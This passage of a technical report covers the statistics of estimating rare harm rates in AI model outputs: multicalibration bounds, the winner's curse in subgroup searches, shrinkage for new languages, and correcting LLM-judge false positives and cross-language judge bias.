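Bharti and colleagues tested the bound by hiding race, sex or both from decision-tree models. The table shows the largest multicalibration error that the bound allowed before and after they corrected the predictions on the proxy groups.

| Prediction task | Hidden attribute | Before | After |
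|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Race | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Public health insurance | Sex | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Fluid around the lungs, from X-rays | Race and sex | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The researchers could calculate the true errors, which were below the bounds. Correction is therefore worthwhile even with imperfect groups, at least for a poorly calibrated model. Two other X-ray models started with bounds of 0.11 and 0.12, and correcting these models made almost no difference.

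The guarantee is too loose to be useful for rare harms. In the example above, the classifier misclassifies 1.09% of inputs, and a good predictor's MSE is about equal to the overall harm rate, 22 per 100,000. The term added for proxy error is then about 154 per 100,000, seven times the overall harm rate. An evaluator who needs a guarantee has to check group membership directly.

### Subgroups found by searching the labels

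Some subgroups are found by searching for combinations of features with high harm rates. The measured harm rate in such a subgroup will usually be higher than the true rate, because the search tends to pick subgroups whose measured rates are high partly by chance. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) calls this the winner's curse and warns that ordinary confidence intervals for such subgroups contain the true value too rarely.

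In the earlier example of 200 identical subgroups with a true rate of 20 per 100,000, the highest observed rate averages 68. Splitting the same outputs more finely would push the highest observed rates further above the true rate. With 6,000 combinations of about 333 outputs each, about 13 combinations would contain two or more harmful outputs by chance, an observed rate of at least 600 per 100,000.

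Comparing the best and worst groups has the same problem. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* simulated ten languages with the same 10% error rate. The gap between the best and worst languages averaged 9.2 percentage points with 100 test cases per language, and was still 4.6 points with 400.

Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, did not solve this. They never included a true gap of zero, because a maximum minus a minimum can't be negative. When the true gap was 10 points, the 95% intervals contained it only 64% to 76% of the time. The paper recommends shuffling the outcomes between languages to see how large a gap would arise by chance.

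Sample splitting avoids the winner's curse by using one part of the data to find subgroups and another to estimate their rates. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), a paper on failure audits of language models, likewise treats the high-error groups found by a search as candidates that need separate validation. Splitting requires no assumptions about how the search works, but *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (2026) notes that the smaller sample makes real differences harder to find.

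*Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (2025) simulated this trade-off, using 1,000 people to find subgroups and another 500 to estimate treatment effects in them. Intervals from the separate sample reached at least the intended 95% coverage but were much wider. Methods that reused the first sample did badly if they didn't shrink the effect estimates.

For rare harms, splitting the existing labels leaves too few harmful outputs in each half. Half of a combination with 333 outputs would contain an average of 0.03 harmful outputs at the ordinary rate, and only 0.3 at ten times that rate. A second round of labelling, as suggested earlier for flagged subgroups, works better.

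Shrinkage also protects against the winner's curse if the model is right and is fitted to every combination searched. An evaluator who fitted the model only to the 13 combinations that stood out would shrink them toward an average that was far too high.

### A subgroup that appears after release

When a developer adds a language, there are no labelled outputs in that language yet, so the credibility weight Z is zero and the estimate equals the reference value. The spread in rates between existing subgroups shows how uncertain that estimate is. If true rates follow a gamma distribution with a mean of 20 per 100,000 and a coefficient of variation of 1, the new subgroup's rate has a 95% chance of lying between 0.5 and 74 per 100,000.

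A more specific reference value narrows the range. If known characteristics of the language reduce the remaining CV to 0.5, the range around a prediction of 20 is 5 to 44. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) recommends adding such group-level characteristics to partial-pooling models because they significantly improve predictions for groups not in the data.

Some evidence suggests that this could work for languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages. Its statistical model predicted safety failures with an AUC of 0.940, where AUC is the chance of ranking a random failure above a random success. When a language was left out of the fitting, the AUC was still 0.875.

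That is a good result for ranking, but a predictor can rank outputs correctly and still overestimate every rate tenfold. Simple rules about languages can also mislead. In the same study, 22 of the 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, which have little training data.

A reference value is least useful when the subgroup exists because of something new, such as a voice feature or a jailbreak. The evaluator then has no good reason to think that the subgroup's rate comes from the same distribution as the other subgroups' rates, and even the wide range may be too narrow.

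### False positives can outnumber real harm

Errors by the judge can be more damaging than errors by the classifier. Let p be the true harm rate, r the judge's recall and f its false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless outputs it labels harmful. The judge flags a share r of the harmful outputs and a share f of the rest, so

measured rate = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

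p = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

Dobi and colleagues point out that false positives dominate when violations are rare. If the true rate is 0.1%, a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1% gives a measured rate of about 0.2% with perfect recall, or 0.19% with 90% recall. If the true rate is 20 per 100,000, the judge with 90% recall would flag 118 outputs per 100,000, and 85% of those would be harmless. Missed harm has a more limited effect, since 90% recall on its own lowers the measured rate by a tenth, however rare the harm is.

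Pinterest therefore writes its labelling instructions to minimise false positives while keeping recall acceptable. It normally publishes the uncorrected rate, but applies the correction when the estimated false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the judge's overall bias approaches the smallest change the company wants to detect. For most rare harms, a judge would have to be very accurate to stay under the first limit. At a true rate of 20 per 100,000, it could mislabel only about two harmless outputs in 100,000.

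### How judges create differences between subgroups

Suppose English and Swahili both have a true harm rate of 20 per 100,000, and the judge has a recall of 90% in each. Its false-positive rate is 10 per 100,000 in English and 100 per 100,000 in Swahili. The measured harm rates are then 28 and 118 per 100,000, so Swahili's rate looks about four times as high.

Shrinkage can't remove differences in the judge's false-positive rate between languages, just as it can't remove differences in red-teamers' skill, because the variance estimator treats them as real differences in harm. If 20 languages all had a true rate of 20 per 100,000, and the judge's false-positive rates across them had a mean and standard deviation of 50 per 100,000 each, Z would be 0.95 with 50,000 outputs per language.

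Using one correction for every language can widen a false gap between them. If the evaluator applied the average false-positive rate of 55 to both the English and Swahili results, the corrected rates would be −30 and 70. The false gap would grow from 90 to 100 because the formula divides it by r − f, which is less than 1.

Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this amplification affects any method that reuses one set of error rates where the judge's errors differ. In a test on biology questions, a shared correction ranked the better of two models as worse, with high confidence.

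High overall accuracy doesn't rule out such errors. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about invented cities, films and scientists under six kinds of prompt, and used an automatic scorer to detect unsupported claims. The scorer's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.916 overall, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the prompts. With only 48 responses per prompt, chance could explain that range.

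A larger matched comparison was more convincing. One form of pressure raised the share of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points according to the scorer, but by 2.3 points according to each of two other language models used as reference raters. No people labelled the answers, so the study is better evidence that the judges disagreed than of which one was right.

### Evidence from languages and topics

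*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by government AI institutes and other official bodies. An AI judge and human annotators labelled responses from two models in ten languages. The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on 5% or less in four other languages. In the most common type of disagreement, the judge accepted a response that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. Disagreement was highest for jailbreaks in the non-English languages where they were tested, and for privacy in English.

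Other audits found similar variation:

- *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared Qwen Guard, a safety classifier, with human labels on 50 prompts per language. They agreed on 100% in Korean, 86% in Bengali and Telugu, and 70% in Swahili. The annotators read Korean translations of the responses, which may have affected their labels.
- *IndicSafe* (2026) checked GPT-4o's safety labels in South Asian languages against a human audit of 5% of the responses. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.64, where 1 is perfect.
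- *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a safety classifier that still tends to flag text simply for being in a non-Latin script. Its developers reduced the problem, but it is now the classifier's dominant error.
- *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that every judge rated fewer than 10% of queries about violence as safe. On a set of misuse queries, most of which the judges considered safe, one judge differed sharply from the others.

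*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* measured missed harm and false positives separately. The larger of its two Qwen3Guard models missed 9% of implicit hate in English, 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written in Latin script. But it flagged fewer harmless look-alikes in Hindi than in English, so someone who checked only false positives would think it treated Hindi speakers best. If a harm judge had the same recall and no false positives, and the true harm rate were 20 per 100,000 in both English and Hindi, the measured rates would be about 18 per 100,000 in English and 5 in Hindi.

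These studies are good evidence that judges' errors vary, but their figures don't transfer to ordinary traffic. The test cases were mostly harmful or deliberately confusing, and the false-positive rate can't be calculated from overall agreement. Fifty prompts are also too few to tell whether a judge mislabels one harmless output in 1,000 or one in 100,000.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats judge bias as a multicalibration problem. It defines groups by the attributes that bias a judge and corrects the judge's confidence within each group and confidence band. On five benchmarks where judges chose the better of two answers, this reduced known biases and improved accuracy. A harm judge could use the same method, but it would need enough checked labels for every combination of group and confidence band.

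### How many labels does the correction need?

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance formula for the corrected rate. With n outputs labelled by the judge, and with m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful outputs checked by people, it is

variance = [ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / (r − f)²

where q is the measured rate. The judge is cheap to run, so n can be very large. For rare harms p² is tiny, and about a hundred known harmful outputs are enough to estimate recall. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from f.

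The table assumes a true rate of 20 per 100,000 and a recall of 90%. The last column shows how many harmless outputs people must check to keep the standard error due to f at or below 5 per 100,000.

| False positives per 100,000 | Measured rate per 100,000 | Share of flags that are false | Harmless outputs to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 28 | 36% | 49,000 |
| 100 | 118 | 85% | 494,000 |
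| 1,000 | 1,018 | 98% | 5 million |

An evaluator needs these numbers for every subgroup in which the judge might behave differently. Without a judge, people could reach the same precision by labelling 80,000 random outputs. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the corrected judge is better than human labels alone, given the same number of randomly chosen human labels. With the recall and harm rate used here, the judge meets that condition only if its false-positive rate is below about 14 per 100,000. They also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. None met the condition for that task, although one met it on an easier benchmark.

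The correction can be useless if the validation sample is small. If people check 10,000 harmless outputs and find no false positives, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 30 per 100,000 by the rule of three, which is more than the harm rate. Crayton corrected one comparison using 48 checked responses per prompt and got an increase of 3.2 percentage points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

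The correction stays valid even if harmful outputs make up a larger share of the validation set than of the traffic, as long as the judge's recall and false-positive rate are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference loses its guarantee when the validation set has this larger share. But picking harmless outputs because they are difficult to judge would make the estimate of f too high. Pinterest draws its validation outputs from the same probability sample as its daily estimates, because the judge's errors may depend on an item's risk or popularity.

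Checking the flagged outputs usually takes far fewer human labels than estimating f. In the Swahili example, the judge would flag about 118 of 100,000 outputs, and people would check all of them and confirm about 18. Dividing 18 by the judge's recall of 90% gives an estimated harm rate of 20 per 100,000, with a standard error of about 5. Estimating f for the same judge would take 494,000 labels.

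The result still depends on recall in that language. If recall were 60%, the estimate would average 13 instead of 20. Harmful outputs from red-teaming can provide a rough estimate of recall, but the judge may catch them more or less often than ordinary harmful outputs. Checking a random sample of unflagged outputs would avoid this problem, but people would have to read a great many to find any harm the judge missed.

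Human reviewers also make mistakes, especially on borderline outputs. Vij and colleagues report that annotators occasionally changed their own judgments when they saw the same prompt again. If a reviewer wrongly confirmed 10% of the 100 false flags, the count would rise from 18 to 28. A majority vote of three such reviewers, the method Pinterest uses to validate its labels, would wrongly confirm about three of the false flags if the reviewers' errors were independent. Errors on borderline outputs often won't be independent, because the same ambiguity can mislead all three reviewers.
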